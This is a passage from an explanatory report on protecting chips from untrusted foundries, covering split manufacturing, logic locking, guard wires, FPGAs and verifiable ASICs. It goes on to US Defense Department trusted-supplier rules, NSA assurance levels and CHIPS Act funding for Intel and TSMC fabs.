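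These tests are good evidence that two fabs can make one working chip. But both fabs in the Vaidyanathan test used 130 nm technology, so it doesn't show that an old fab can finish an advanced fab's wafers. GlobalFoundries also took over IBM's Vermont fab in 2015, so one company now owns both of the supposedly independent fabs.

### Guessing the missing wires

Layout software places connected cells close together to save area and time. Two unconnected wire ends that are near each other therefore probably belong together, and a foundry can use this to guess the missing wires. In 2013 Rajendran and colleagues combined proximity with a few simple rules, such as excluding connections that would create a loop, and recovered 96 per cent of the missing connections in a set of small test circuits.

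The largest of those circuits had about 3,500 gates, and guessing works much less well on bigger ones. In the studies that Perez and Pagliarini compare, the best result was 17 per cent for a circuit with 94,000 gates and 5.5 per cent for one with 847,000.

Even guessing 96 per cent of the missing connections correctly may not be enough to copy a chip. If 100 connections are missing and each guess independently has a 96 per cent chance of being right, the chance of getting them all right is only 1.7 per cent. *Obfuscating the Interconnects* (2020) similarly objects that some published attacks produce only lists of probable connections, not a complete circuit.

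However, a foundry doesn't need a complete circuit to add a Trojan, and might need only a few correct connections around one important block. Perez and Pagliarini point out that regular structures such as memories are easy to recognise from the lower layers alone.

By 2019 researchers had also treated the missing wiring as a logic puzzle and used a solver program to recover a circuit that behaved identically to the original, even with 94,000 gates. But Rekhi and colleagues note that most methods of uncovering a hidden design need a working chip for comparison. A foundry would not normally have one during the first production run, though it could buy one before the second.

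The designer can make guessing harder by moving more wires above the cut. In the circuit with 3,500 gates, one such method reduced the share of correct guesses from 98 per cent to zero, but it added 17 per cent to the area and 9 per cent to the power use. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) proposes adding gates that work only with a secret key, which the trusted fab builds into the upper wiring. Security then depends on the key, not on how hard the wires are to guess. None of these measures protects the design if somebody at the design company leaks the netlist.

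### Could split manufacturing work at the leading edge?

The best place to cut for security is just above the transistors, where the most connections are missing. But the trusted fab would then have to connect to the smallest wires on the chip. The vertical connections it adds, called vias, must land fully on the wires below:

width of lower wire ≥ width of via + 2 × safety margin

For example, a fab that makes vias 100 nm wide and needs a 20 nm margin on each side can connect only to wires at least 140 nm wide. The finest wires on a leading-edge chip are tens of nanometres apart. Perez and Pagliarini conclude that the trusted fab can't use a truly old process, though one a few generations behind might be good enough.

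Cutting at a higher metal layer, where the wires are wider, makes the trusted fab's job easier but hides much less of the design. In one large test circuit, a cut at the eighth metal layer left 1.2 per cent as many loose wire ends as a cut at the second.

Backside power would probably make splitting even harder, because the fab wires the front of the wafer before the back. If a trusted fab finished the front, it would also have to thin the wafer and wire the back, or return the wafer to the foundry it was hiding the design from.

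The commercial obstacles may be even larger. Pagliarini notes that foundries normally deliver finished wafers and have no standard arrangement for handing over unfinished ones. The two fabs would also have to agree on materials, alignment and how to inspect wafers on arrival. Nenni (2019), in *Physical Design for Secure Split Manufacturing of ICs*, calls the manufacturing problems "daunting, but solvable" and worries more about whether the first foundry could still reconstruct the design or add a Trojan.

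A more practical option is to divide the product into separate chips. Pagliarini suggests having a trusted fab make the parts that control the system and an advanced foundry make the parts that do heavy computation. Each fab then delivers finished chips. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) describes a version in which several small chips sit on an interposer, a base layer that connects them. If a trusted fab makes the interposer, the foundry that makes the small chips never sees how they are connected.

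This hides the system but not the circuits inside each chip. If one chip contains a complete encryption circuit, the foundry can still recognise it. The buyer also needs trusted packaging, and Coleman's panel considered packaging one of the riskiest stages.

### Locking the chip with a key

Logic locking makes a chip depend on a secret key. The simplest lock is an XOR gate on an existing wire, with the normal signal as one input and one bit of the key as the other. The signal passes through unchanged if the bit is 0 and comes out inverted if it is 1. An XNOR gate does the reverse.

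A design with 128 of these gates has 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The buyer loads the right one after manufacture, so any extra chips the foundry makes and sells will not work properly. Adding 128 gates to a processor with 100,000 would increase the total by only about 0.1 per cent, though stronger schemes need more circuitry.

Another method locks the order in which the chip moves between states. The chip starts in a set of extra states and reaches normal operation only after receiving the right sequence of inputs. Pagliarini says the method can have almost no effect on area, power or speed.

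The early schemes relied on having too many keys for an attacker to try. In 2015 Subramanyan, Ray and Malik showed that an attacker with the locked design and a working chip doesn't have to try them all. A solver program finds an input for which different keys would produce different outputs. The attacker tries this input on the working chip and discards every key that would have produced the wrong output. If each test eliminated half of the remaining keys, 128 tests would be enough to find a 128-bit key.

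*LockForge* (2025) explains that this attack changed designers' goals. Some began to build locks in which each wrong key causes errors for very few inputs, so that each test eliminates few keys. But a chip with a wrong key then works nearly all the time, which may be good enough for a pirate. The special circuitry can also be distinctive enough for an attacker to find and remove.

Later schemes were designed to fix these problems, but new attacks followed. CAS-Lock, from 2019, was meant to produce more errors without becoming easier to solve. *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* (2026) cites a 2021 paper that broke CAS-Lock and its variants by using traces the lock left in the circuit. Mathematical proofs don't rule out new attacks either, because a proof covers only the kinds of attack considered when it was written. *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (2025) cites a machine-learning attack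 on "provably secure" locks that doesn't need a working chip.

The latest results are no better for ordinary locks. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) reports that known attacks, limited to three days on a 32-processor server, broke several state-of-the-art schemes with little computing effort. The paper concludes that attackers have broken, or will break, any lock that doesn't rest on something like a well-tested cipher.

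The same paper proposes a lock based on lightweight cryptography, and the solver-based and structural attacks did not find its key within the test's time limit. That result is encouraging, but a foundry usually has a design for about three months, and a buyer may need to protect it for decades. Independent testing is also difficult because, according to *LockForge*, most published schemes come without a reference implementation.

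Even a perfect lock would depend on keeping the key secret. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) warns that with traditional locking, a leaked key can expose the complete design. The foundry makes the part of the chip that will store the key, so it could try to add a Trojan there that leaks the key.

Logic locking is mainly a defence against copying and overbuilding. Pagliarini says it also makes malicious changes harder, but to a lesser extent. It has much better software support than the other ways of hiding a design, and in 2021 he thought makers of consumer electronics might adopt it.

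### Filling the empty space

An attacker can make room for a Trojan by removing the inactive filler cells from the gaps in a layout. To prevent this, a designer can fill the gaps with working cells that form a test circuit, so that removing some of them makes a test fail. Filling every gap would leave no room to route the wires. In practice, working cells can occupy at most about 95 per cent of the places in an area, according to research that Trippel and colleagues cite. An area with 10,000 places would still have 500 empty ones, and the A2 Trojan needs only 20.

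Trippel and colleagues built a framework called ICAS to measure how vulnerable a layout is to Trojans. The designer marks the important signals in the code, and the software finds the corresponding wires in the finished layout. It then measures the size of the empty areas, how much other parts block the surface of each important wire, and how far an attacker would have to run a wire from an empty area to an exposed stretch of one of those wires. It uses these measurements to count the ways an attacker could fit in a particular Trojan.

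The researchers made 60 layouts of the OR1200, the processor used in the A2 experiment. They varied how densely the software packed the cells, the clock speed and how quickly signals had to switch. Denser layouts had fewer large gaps, but some remained even at 90 per cent density. ICAS took between 38 seconds and 18 minutes for each layout, so a designer could use it to compare several versions.

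Trippel and colleagues also tested a method that fills the gaps nearest to important circuits first. It reduced the number of ways to add a Trojan to three designs, but did not eliminate them. Even the effective defences they tested left tens to thousands of possible attacks. But ICAS counts only the Trojans specified by its user, and covers only those that add circuitry.

### Surrounding critical wires

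A Trojan must also connect to a wire that is useful to the attacker, so Trippel and colleagues proposed surrounding important wires with guard wires that leave no place to attach a new wire.

The designer first marks the important signals. Software traces each one back through two levels of gates, because an attacker could interfere with a signal before it reaches its final wire. The software then lays out the wires along these paths and surrounds them with guard wires before placing the rest of the chip.

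An attacker could try to get past the guard wires by deleting or moving them, so the buyer has to test them after manufacture. If the attacker has deleted a guard wire, it will no longer conduct electricity from end to end. If the attacker has moved a whole group away, those wires will no longer pick up the usual interference from the wires they protect.

The hardest change to detect is a small detour in one guard wire. The proposed test sends a fast pulse down the wire and times its reflections, which reveal the wire's length and bends. In the 45 nm process studied, the smallest useful detour on the lowest layers is 0.28 micrometres. This delays the pulse by about 1.8 femtoseconds in each direction (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). The best instruments have an error of about 2.6 femtoseconds, so the tester has to repeat the measurement. In simulation, 14 measurements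 were enough for 95 per cent confidence and 24 for 99 per cent.

The guard wires blocked every exposed surface of the chosen wires in a processor, an encryption circuit and a signal-processing circuit, leaving no way to attach A2 to them. They changed power and speed by less than 1 per cent and added about a minute to a ten-minute run of the layout software. The encryption circuit had more than 1,000 wires to protect, so its wiring became noticeably denser.

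These results come from layouts and simulations, not finished chips. Newer nodes would also be harder to test. If the wires were five times closer together, the smallest detour would be five times shorter, and the same instrument would need about 25 times as many measurements. Trippel and colleagues expect the instruments to improve as transistors get faster.

Guard wires also protect only against Trojans that attach to the wires the designer chose. They don't stop an attacker from replacing one standard cell with another, as in the backdoor that Dorschel and colleagues designed for the Ibex processor. A designer could also avoid look-alike cells, but would still need to inspect the finished chips for other swaps. Pagliarini calls layout changes a "very limited" defence against an untrusted foundry, partly because advanced nodes leave designers less freedom to make them.

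Designers could also put sensors on the chip to detect the rapid switching that triggers A2. But the foundry makes the sensors too, and Trippel and colleagues point out that the buyer couldn't tell if the foundry had disabled them.

### Leaving the logic out until later

An FPGA hides the buyer's circuit from the foundry, because the buyer loads it only after manufacture. The chip implements much of the circuit in lookup tables, small memories that store the output for every combination of inputs. A table with six inputs stores 64 bits, so it can perform any of 2^64 functions, or about 1.8 × 10^19, whereas an XOR lock on a wire leaves the foundry only two possibilities. Because the foundry doesn't know which function a table will perform, or which wire will carry a key or a privilege bit, a Trojan aimed at the buyer's own circuit is much harder to plan.

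This flexibility needs extra transistors and wiring, so an FPGA is larger, slower and less energy-efficient than an ASIC designed for the same job. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a few hundred radios but not for a processor that already needs the best transistors available.

An FPGA also has fixed parts that the foundry can study, including the circuits that load and protect the configuration. The undocumented access route in Actel's ProASIC3 came from the designer, but a foundry could target the same kind of circuit with a Trojan.

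A designer can limit the cost by using a small block of configurable logic for only the most sensitive part of an ordinary ASIC. In 2021, Pagliarini described this as an emerging approach. The foundry would still see everything outside that block.

### Checking the answers

A buyer can check the chip's results instead of trying to keep Trojans out. The simplest way is to repeat the work on a slower chip from a trusted fab. Another is to compare the outputs of two versions of the chip, each made by a different foundry. That fails if the foundries collude, and only three companies make leading-edge chips. Using two foundries could also mean paying for two physical designs and two sets of masks.

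Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016), in *Verifiable ASICs*, proposed a way to check an untrusted chip's answers without repeating all of its work. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes a fast chip, called the prover, which does the computation and produces evidence that the answer is right. A slower chip from a trusted fab, called the verifier, checks this evidence. The verifier could even be an old processor made before anyone worried about hardware Trojans.

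The designer breaks the computation into layers of additions and multiplications. The prover gives its answer, and the verifier asks a random question about the last layer. The reply turns the claim about that layer into a claim about the one before it. This repeats until the claim is about the original input, which the verifier already has, so it can check that claim directly. A prover that gave a wrong answer would have to keep producing consistent replies to questions it couldn't predict.

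The chance that a wrong answer gets through is less than:

(log₂(number of outputs) + 5 × layers × log₂(operations per layer)) ÷ size of the number system

For 20 layers of 16,384 operations, with 16,384 outputs and numbers up to about 2^61, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is around one in 1.6 quadrillion. This guarantee holds no matter how the foundry altered the prover or how much computing power the prover has. A Trojan like A2 could still change the prover's answer, but the verifier would almost certainly reject it.

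The difficulty is the extra work for the prover, which Wahby and colleagues report is at least 100,000 times the work of the computation itself in general-purpose systems of this kind. They used a more efficient protocol and relied on the large difference between old and new chips. As a rule of thumb, a circuit's area shrinks with the square of its feature size and its energy use with the cube. Going from 350 nm to 7 nm would cut area by a factor of 2,500 and energy use by a factor of 125,000. The real gain is probably smaller, because 7 nm is only a nominal size.

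Their system, Zebra, beats running everything on the trusted chip only under these conditions:

- The trusted fab is more than a decade behind the untrusted one.
- The job involves tens of thousands of operations and consists naturally of additions and multiplications.
- Many of those operations can run in parallel.

With a 350 nm verifier and a 7 nm prover, Zebra did two to three times better than the trusted chip alone on large versions of a calculation common in signal processing. It did about twice as well on a cryptographic operation when several hundred copies ran at once. Wahby and colleagues based these figures on circuit designs, simulations and cost models, and did not have the chips made. Even where Zebra outperformed the trusted chip, it needed orders of magnitude more resources than using the untrusted chip without checks.

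Zebra also needs a regular supply of data prepared in advance by a trusted computer, which the operator would receive on a hard drive. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, calls this assumption "preposterous". Their new system, Giraffe, breaks even with about 30 copies of a computation running in parallel, counting the work of preparing the data. It can handle computations 500 times larger than Zebra can, but it still needs a large technology gap.

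The method is therefore least useful to countries with good fabs of their own. GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process is only about seven years older than TSMC's 2 nm one, so the US Department of Defense would probably do better to run a suitable job directly on a trusted 12 nm chip. A country whose only fab is several decades behind would gain more from the method.

Checking answers doesn't keep the design secret or stop a chip from leaking data. The system's builder has to isolate the prover so it can communicate only with the verifier. If the prover stops working, the verifier can detect this but can't do the whole computation quickly itself.

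### Comparing the defences

| Method | What it protects | Extra cost | Needs a trusted fab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split manufacturing | Confidentiality, and integrity to some extent | About 5% of performance in tests; more if the designer moves extra wires | Yes, for the upper wiring |
| Separate chips on a trusted interposer | Confidentiality of the whole system, but not of each chip | Depends on how the designer divides the system | Yes, for the interposer |
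| Logic locking | Confidentiality, mainly against copying and overbuilding | Small for simple locks; more for stronger ones | No, but the buyer must load the key securely |
| Filling empty space | Integrity, against Trojans that need room | Harder wiring and possibly lower speed | No |
| Guard wires | Integrity of the chosen wires | About 1%, plus specialised testing | No |
| FPGA | Confidentiality of the buyer's circuit; makes targeted Trojans harder | More area and power, and lower speed, than an ASIC | No |
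| Verifiable ASIC | Integrity of the results | Orders of magnitude more than the untrusted chip alone | Yes, for the verifier |

For a large leading-edge chip, guard wires are the most promising protection against added Trojans, because they cost little and don't need a second fab. Trippel and colleagues suggest using them first and then filling the gaps near important circuits. An FPGA is a stronger option for a buyer who mainly wants to keep a small circuit secret, provided the FPGA is fast enough.

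## How do governments buy chips from foundries they do not control?

Governments mostly buy the same chips as everyone else. They apply special rules mainly to chips designed specifically for them, and even then a senior official can sometimes approve an ordinary commercial foundry. In the United States, the Pentagon's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), known as Instruction 5200.44, states when a programme must use an accredited supplier. Instruction 5200.50, from June 2025, adds other ways to gain confidence in a chip.

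### The choices facing a weapons programme

A programme that needs a processor for a military radio can buy a standard commercial part, if one is good enough, without looking for an accredited supplier. If the part is critical, the programme still has to manage the risk by using intelligence about the supplier, testing for vulnerabilities and guarding against counterfeits. An FPGA is also a standard part, but the NSA treats it as custom in its guidance because the buyer configures it for a particular job.

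If no standard part will do, the programme needs a custom chip, or ASIC. Instruction 5200.44 requires an accredited supplier for custom chips in national security systems and other systems critical to military or intelligence missions. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) reviews its accreditations every year. It can also sign long-term supply contracts for the whole department, so a programme doesn't have to negotiate with a foundry alone.

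When no accredited supplier is available, the head of the military department or defence agency responsible for the programme must approve any other source. The instruction lists what to consider, including test results and intelligence about the supplier, but its policy section sets no minimum standard for either.

Instruction 5200.50 also includes evidence-based assurance, which the Department of Defense defines as "justified confidence" based on a logical evaluation of evidence and data. The evidence includes test results, the chip's security features, the use of an accredited supplier and the programme's plan for managing circuit blocks from outside suppliers.

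| Choice | When a programme can use it | What the buyer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Standard part | A commercial chip or FPGA meets the need | Tests and information about the supplier |
| Accredited supplier | DMEA has accredited a process that meets the need | Vetted people and processes |
| Evidence-based assurance | Alongside the other choices, and possibly alone for less critical systems | Test results and other data |
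| Component head's approval | No accredited supplier is available | An official's judgement of the remaining risk |

Instructions 5200.50 and 5200.44 don't fit together neatly. Instruction 5200.50 lets components use accredited suppliers, evidence-based assurance, methods approved by the component head, or any combination of these. But it also directs them to follow 5200.44 when they buy custom chips. The most natural reading is that a programme with good evidence still needs approval to buy a critical ASIC from an unaccredited foundry, and that the component head would use the evidence to decide.

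Programmes have fewer choices at the leading edge. In 2023, the most advanced process DMEA had accredited was 12 nm. Until it accredits a leading-edge process, the component head must approve any leading-edge ASIC for a critical system.

### How the GPS programme got its chip

Both the accreditation rule and US export rules kept the military GPS programme from using a commercial foundry. The export rules limited the sharing of technical data about defence equipment with foreigners. A company needs a licence for each foreign person who sees such data, which is awkward for a foundry with an international workforce.

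The programme dealt with the export rules by leaving the military features out of the design and loading them after manufacture. In August 2019 the State Department clarified that the munitions restrictions did not apply to a chip if nobody had yet programmed any of its defence-specific parts. It later ruled that the GPS chips, as manufactured, fell outside those restrictions.

To get around the accreditation rule, the programme analysed the risks of using a commercial foundry and explained how it would reduce them. The Pentagon's acquisition chief approved this approach as a pilot. According to Coleman, the approach overlapped by more than 80 per cent with the department's later draft guidance for the lowest level of assurance. The programme asked companies for bids in December 2019. It would have had to wait until March 2023 for GlobalFoundries' 14 nm process to gain accreditation.

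Loading the military features after the chip is made keeps them secret from the foundry, as with an FPGA, but it doesn't stop the foundry from altering the rest of the chip.

### Trusting people or trusting data

By 2020 some Pentagon officials wanted to replace the trusted foundry. That May, the department's director of research and engineering for modernisation told an industry forum that the model had failed, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022). The department would adopt "zero trust", which means assuming that nothing it buys is safe and checking everything.

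Officials gave the inspectors two main reasons. A leading-edge fab needs specialists from around the world, so it can't follow the trusted foundry rules and still compete. The rules also didn't account for designs like the GPS chip, in which the buyer adds the critical information after manufacture.

A trusted foundry relies on cleared people and mostly protects secrets. The alternative, which the department called quantifiable assurance, relies on data that a foundry already collects to control quality. It mainly protects the chip's integrity. Coleman's panel gives some examples of what a buyer could look for:

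- An unexpected delay might have given someone time to tamper with a batch.
- Production records might reveal extra chips.
- Differences in processing might mean that the foundry had treated one customer's wafers differently.

An employee with a security clearance can still sabotage a chip, and the panel said nobody can prove this hasn't happened. Data checks can't stop an uncleared engineer from seeing a classified layout. They also rely on the foundry's own data, so an insider who can alter a mask might be able to alter the records too.

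Comparing different records would make such a deception harder, because the false records would have to agree with the rest. In the department's pilot, however, reviewers mostly looked at each type of data separately and found it very difficult to compare the types by hand.

### The missed deadline

Congress required the Department of Defense (DoD) to set security standards for buying chips by 1 January 2021, and to apply them to purchases from the start of 2023. The DoD Inspector General found that the department had missed the first deadline and was still working on them in October 2021. Officials blamed a late start, the pandemic and the departure of key staff. They had begun the move to quantifiable assurance in earnest only in July 2020.

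The NSA was supposed to help lead the work and analyse the threats. In April 2021 it declined to co-lead because it could not expand its capacity quickly enough. It later sent an estimate of what it would need for a supporting role.

The department also disagreed with the inspectors about its aims. In April 2022 a deputy under secretary wrote that planning a transition was impossible until somebody had proved that the new method gave enough protection. He also said the inspectors had mischaracterised the trusted foundry's effectiveness. They replied that they had not judged its effectiveness, and that his own office's documents had called its security methods "outdated" and said that accreditation was being phased out.

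A congressional committee worried that this demand for proof had created an "insurmountable hurdle", and ordered the review that Coleman led. The concern was reasonable, because no security model is easy to prove. The department wanted proof that the new method provided a level of protection that nobody had demonstrated for the old one, at least for chip integrity.

Money was probably not the main obstacle. The fiscal 2022 budget request included $243.2 million for secure design and quantifiable assurance. But when Coleman's panel asked about staffing, the department reported the equivalent of fewer than two full-time people working on policy, standards and guidance, all of them contractors. Another 215 worked on microelectronics assurance more broadly.

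In August 2023 there was still no standard for chip assurance. Instruction 5200.50, which followed nearly two years later, sets general policy but doesn't contain the detailed technical standards the department had been drafting.

### Why the panel wanted both models

The panel called the choice between the two models a "false dichotomy". It thought data checks would add little at an old fab with no automation, because such a fab depends on people and produces less useful data. At a highly automated leading-edge fab, controls on people would be expensive and add little. A classified chip might need both restrictions to protect the design and data checks to protect the silicon.

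The panel recommended adding layers of protection to a foundry's ordinary commercial process, so each programme could choose the ones it needed. One layer would check integrity, another would restrict export-controlled designs, and a third would protect classified ones. Estimates for the classified layer ranged from $200 million to $5 billion, which the panel did not find credible without further analysis. It also said that protecting classified designs did not require a separate production line.

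It also objected to the name "quantifiable assurance", because assurance can't be measured. A buyer can count failed tests or unexplained delays, but those counts don't give the probability that someone has sabotaged a chip. The department's newer term, "evidence-based assurance", avoids this problem.

The department's main pilot produced three chips, two made by Intel and one by GlobalFoundries. Both foundries supplied the data the government asked for. Most of it already existed, but it came in different formats, and companies were reluctant to share proprietary information. Some suppliers of design software required confidentiality agreements before reviewers could look at the software's output. The pilot also uncovered previously undetected vulnerabilities and gaps in the design data.

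These results suggest that the method is practical. However, the pilot covered only the lowest level of assurance, and reviewers were still analysing the manufacturing data when the panel reported. Intel and GlobalFoundries also have more reason to cooperate than most foundries, because both want defence business. The department buys so few chips that TSMC might not think it worthwhile to share the same data.

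The dispute concerns a small share of the chips the department buys. The panel found that the vast majority do not go through the trusted supply chain. The department's work on quantifiable assurance did not cover standard parts either.

The department has only partly combined the two models. In 2022 it described a draft of Instruction 5200.44 that would have required programmes to use quantifiable assurance for critical custom chips even if they came from an accredited supplier. The policy section of the final 2024 version has no such requirement. Under Instruction 5200.50, the department's components must use evidence-based assurance, but only "as applicable", so a programme with an accredited supplier may do little to check its chips for tampering.

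### The NSA's three levels of assurance

A programme also has to decide how much checking is enough. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) sets three levels of assurance for custom chips and FPGAs, based on how much harm would result if the whole system failed or an attacker took control of it.

A Level 1 failure would meaningfully reduce the government's capability, but the armed forces could still carry out their essential tasks. A Level 2 failure would have grave consequences, but backup systems could take over. A Level 3 failure could threaten the existence of the US government or spread across many military systems. The official who approves the programme's major stages chooses the system's level.

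The programme then sets a level for each component. The table shows how the level depends on what would happen to the system if the component failed.

| Level of the system | Negligible effect | Partial loss of function | Unacceptable loss of function | Total mission failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | None | None | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Level 3 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3 |

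If a chip that controls an aircraft's cabin lights shares an unfiltered connection with a Level 3 flight computer, it also needs Level 3, because an attacker could use one to reach the other. Without that connection, it might need only Level 1. The NSA warns that a simple component, such as one that distributes power, can also do great damage.

Each level covers a different range of attacks. The NSA rates an attack by how difficult it is to carry out and how useful it would be to the attacker. The easiest attacks need one available point of access, public technology and little investment. The hardest need several hard-to-reach points of access and a nation's resources. An attack is more useful if the attacker can control its effects and choose which systems it hits.

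Sabotage at a foundry is not necessarily expensive. Perez and Pagliarini's Trojan needed only commercial design software and one rogue employee. The main obstacle would be getting access to the foundry, so programme officials' view of the threat depends largely on how hard they think that is.

### The 2026 guidance for ASICs

On 25 August 2026 the NSA released its catalogue of threats to ASICs and a guide to protecting them at Level 1. Jamison (2026) reports in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* that experts in wafer manufacturing, chip design and supply chains contributed to the Level 1 guide.

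Rambus, which sells security technology for chips, describes three parts of the guide that affect how a programme deals with its foundry:

- The programme must use processes and suppliers accredited by DMEA unless it requests a waiver.
- If any stage of design or manufacture takes place outside the accredited system, the programme should carry out extra checks on that stage.
- The programme has to consider threats to the foundry's process information, the handover of the layout and the manufacture of the wafers, as well as later testing and packaging.

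The guide lists several protections against each threat, and each programme chooses the ones that suit its system. This makes sense for equipment as different as a radio and a satellite, but two programmes using the same foundry could do very different amounts of checking.

The guide mainly covers packages with a single piece of silicon, an important limit at the leading edge, where large processors often combine several pieces from different production lines. The guide also leaves most confidentiality questions to other security rules, so following it would not necessarily stop a foundry from copying a design.

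The NSA plans two more ASIC guides, for Levels 2 and 3. It already has FPGA guides for all three levels, according to *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, a list of its published reports. In 2022 it also expected to produce three guides for standard commercial parts, which the department buys most often, but the list does not include any.

### Do waivers empty the rules?

Officials can easily argue for buying from a supplier that isn't accredited, because the exception applies when no accredited supplier is available, which has been the normal situation at the leading edge. The head of the organisation that wants the chip grants the exception, and may be under pressure to keep a weapon on schedule. Instruction 5200.50 requires components to keep records of their decisions but doesn't require them to publish those records, so outsiders can't tell how often officials approve other suppliers, or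 on what evidence.

The rules have also become more flexible. An earlier version of Instruction 5200.44, quoted in slides by Chesebrough, said that programmes "shall" buy custom chips for critical systems from accredited suppliers. Officials in the Pentagon's central acquisition office rejected the GPS programme's requests for relief from that rule. The 2024 version gives the decision to the component head.

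Opponents of a strict rule reply that it would leave programmes with old chips. When DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process in March 2023, TSMC was already making 3 nm chips in volume. Coleman's panel considered the lack of access to commercial chips a national security threat in itself. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) warns that the department could take its supply of leading-edge chips for granted in 2006 but no longer can.

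That reply is convincing for AI processors and for small, low-power devices such as GPS receivers, but less so for the many weapons that work well with older chips, which may be available from an accredited supplier. The instruction already reflects this distinction by barring programmes from using the exception merely because a commercial foundry is cheaper.

A strict rule would not necessarily make chips safer either, since accreditation doesn't prove that nobody has tampered with them. A chip from an unaccredited foundry could be more trustworthy than one from an accredited foundry if the programme had checked its design, manufacturing data and finished silicon more thoroughly.

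The exception is a real safeguard only if component heads demand enough evidence. They can now compare a programme's plans for a Level 1 ASIC with the NSA's guide, but there is no equivalent guide yet for Levels 2 and 3, where a bad decision would do the most harm. The department could keep the exception but make it stricter by setting a minimum amount of evidence for each level.

### Britain's test for accepting a risk

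Britain's Ministry of Defence has a more explicit test for accepting risks, although it comes from safety management and is not specific to chips. Coleman's panel explains that only people in a designated chain of command, called duty holders, can accept a risk. They must be satisfied that it is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that reducing it further would take money, time or trouble grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

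In the earlier example of a $10 billion aircraft fleet, the expected loss from sabotage was $1 million. Under the British test, the programme would have to pay for a $500,000 inspection that removed the risk. It would probably also have to pay for a $2 million one, because twice the expected loss is not obviously grossly disproportionate. It could refuse to spend $100 million. Under Instruction 5200.44, a US component head must consider the risk, but the policy section sets no limit on spending to reduce it.

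The panel recommended that the Pentagon use a similar test to decide how much protection a chip needs. But the test depends on the probability of sabotage, which nobody knows.

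## Do fabs built at home restore trust?

A fab at home gives a government a shorter supply line and legal power over the fab's workers. That makes chips easier to get, but does much less to protect them from tampering, because most ways of tampering don't depend on where the fab is. The United States has committed tens of billions of dollars to domestic fabs since 2022, mostly through Intel, TSMC and other commercial manufacturers.

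### What the CHIPS Act pays for

The CHIPS and Science Act became law in August 2022. At the time, the United States made about 12 per cent of the world's chips, down from around 37 per cent in the 1990s, according to Albon (2024) in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*. The act provided $52.7 billion for the chip industry. About $39 billion of this was for manufacturing subsidies and $13 billion for research and training, Blessing reports.

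The act also created a tax credit worth 25 per cent of what a company invests in chip manufacturing. Congress raised the rate to 35 per cent in 2025. Companies must compete for grants but not for the credit, which can be worth more. If all the spending on IBS's $28 billion fab qualified, the credit would be worth $7 billion at the original rate. By comparison, TSMC's grant for its whole Arizona site is up to $6.6 billion, according to *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026).

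The government finalised Intel's $7.86 billion grant in November 2024. In August 2025 it agreed to take shares in Intel in return for $8.9 billion that it had awarded but not yet paid. This gave it just under 10 per cent of Intel, without a seat on the board. It also received the right to buy another 5 per cent at a fixed price if Intel stops owning a majority of its foundry business.

The federal government's stake in Intel lets taxpayers share in any recovery, but it also creates a conflict of interest. The Department of Defense has to judge whether Intel's chips are trustworthy enough for its weapons, and the government now loses money if Intel loses business.

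### Prototypes for the Pentagon

The department had started working with Intel on leading-edge chips before the CHIPS Act. In 2021 it chose Intel for RAMP-C (Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial). The aim, according to Albon, was to show that the military could use the newest technology securely without a closed fab of its own.

Intel describes three phases of the programme, which ended in July 2026. In the first, Intel developed its 18A process and the design tools and circuit blocks that customers would need. It then brought in early commercial and defence customers, and in the last phase it helped defence companies make and test product prototypes.

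Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* lists the pilot's customers. Nvidia, Qualcomm, Microsoft and IBM joined during the first two phases, and Boeing and Northrop Grumman joined in July 2023. Two smaller defence suppliers, Trusted Semiconductor Solutions and Reliable MicroSystems, joined under the third phase, which the government awarded in April 2024.

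The government paid for test chips that customers might not have risked making themselves, because Intel's design kit was unfinished and they might have had to redo their designs when it changed. Intel, in turn, learned how potential customers rated 18A on power, performance, area and cost.

Running test chips at a foundry doesn't commit a company to ordering production chips from it. Nvidia later bought $5 billion of Intel's shares, but the deal does not oblige Nvidia to have Intel make any chips.

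### What has Secure Enclave delivered?

RAMP-C was meant to lead to production under a second programme, Secure Enclave, which began in September 2024 and is worth up to $3 billion. The Department of Defense manages it with the Commerce Department and gave Intel the first order. It covers design, fabrication and packaging, and pays for improvements to Intel's commercial fabs. Congress required the money to come from the CHIPS Act, so Intel's ordinary grant is smaller than the $8.5 billion first proposed.

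There is little public evidence of what the Secure Enclave programme has produced. When Intel announced the end of RAMP-C, it described Secure Enclave as the route to high-volume production but named no chip, customer or quantity. Tom's Hardware suggests this may be because the products are sensitive. That is plausible, but without those details outsiders can't tell whether the $3 billion has so far bought chips or only preparations for making them.

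Intel has at least one 18A product for the government, a processor for satellites and other space equipment called Starfire, which it unveiled in July 2026. James (2026) reports in *Intel's new space-grade Starfire chip is a Panther Lake SoC* that Intel designed it for the US government, with its main processor on 18A and its graphics on the older Intel 3 process. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Intel sends its most advanced 18A node into orbit* that Intel's selling point is that it makes the chip in the United States.

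Starfire is based on Panther Lake, Intel's laptop processor. The government is getting a leading-edge chip because a large civilian market had already paid for the fab and most of the design. An entirely new design for a few satellites would be much harder to get on the same terms.

### TSMC's Arizona site

TSMC announced its first Phoenix fab in 2020 as a $12 billion investment. The plan grew to $65 billion for three fabs, then to $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. Before the latest increase, TSMC had already planned six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) says the extra money will add four facilities, for a total of 12 fabs and packaging plants.

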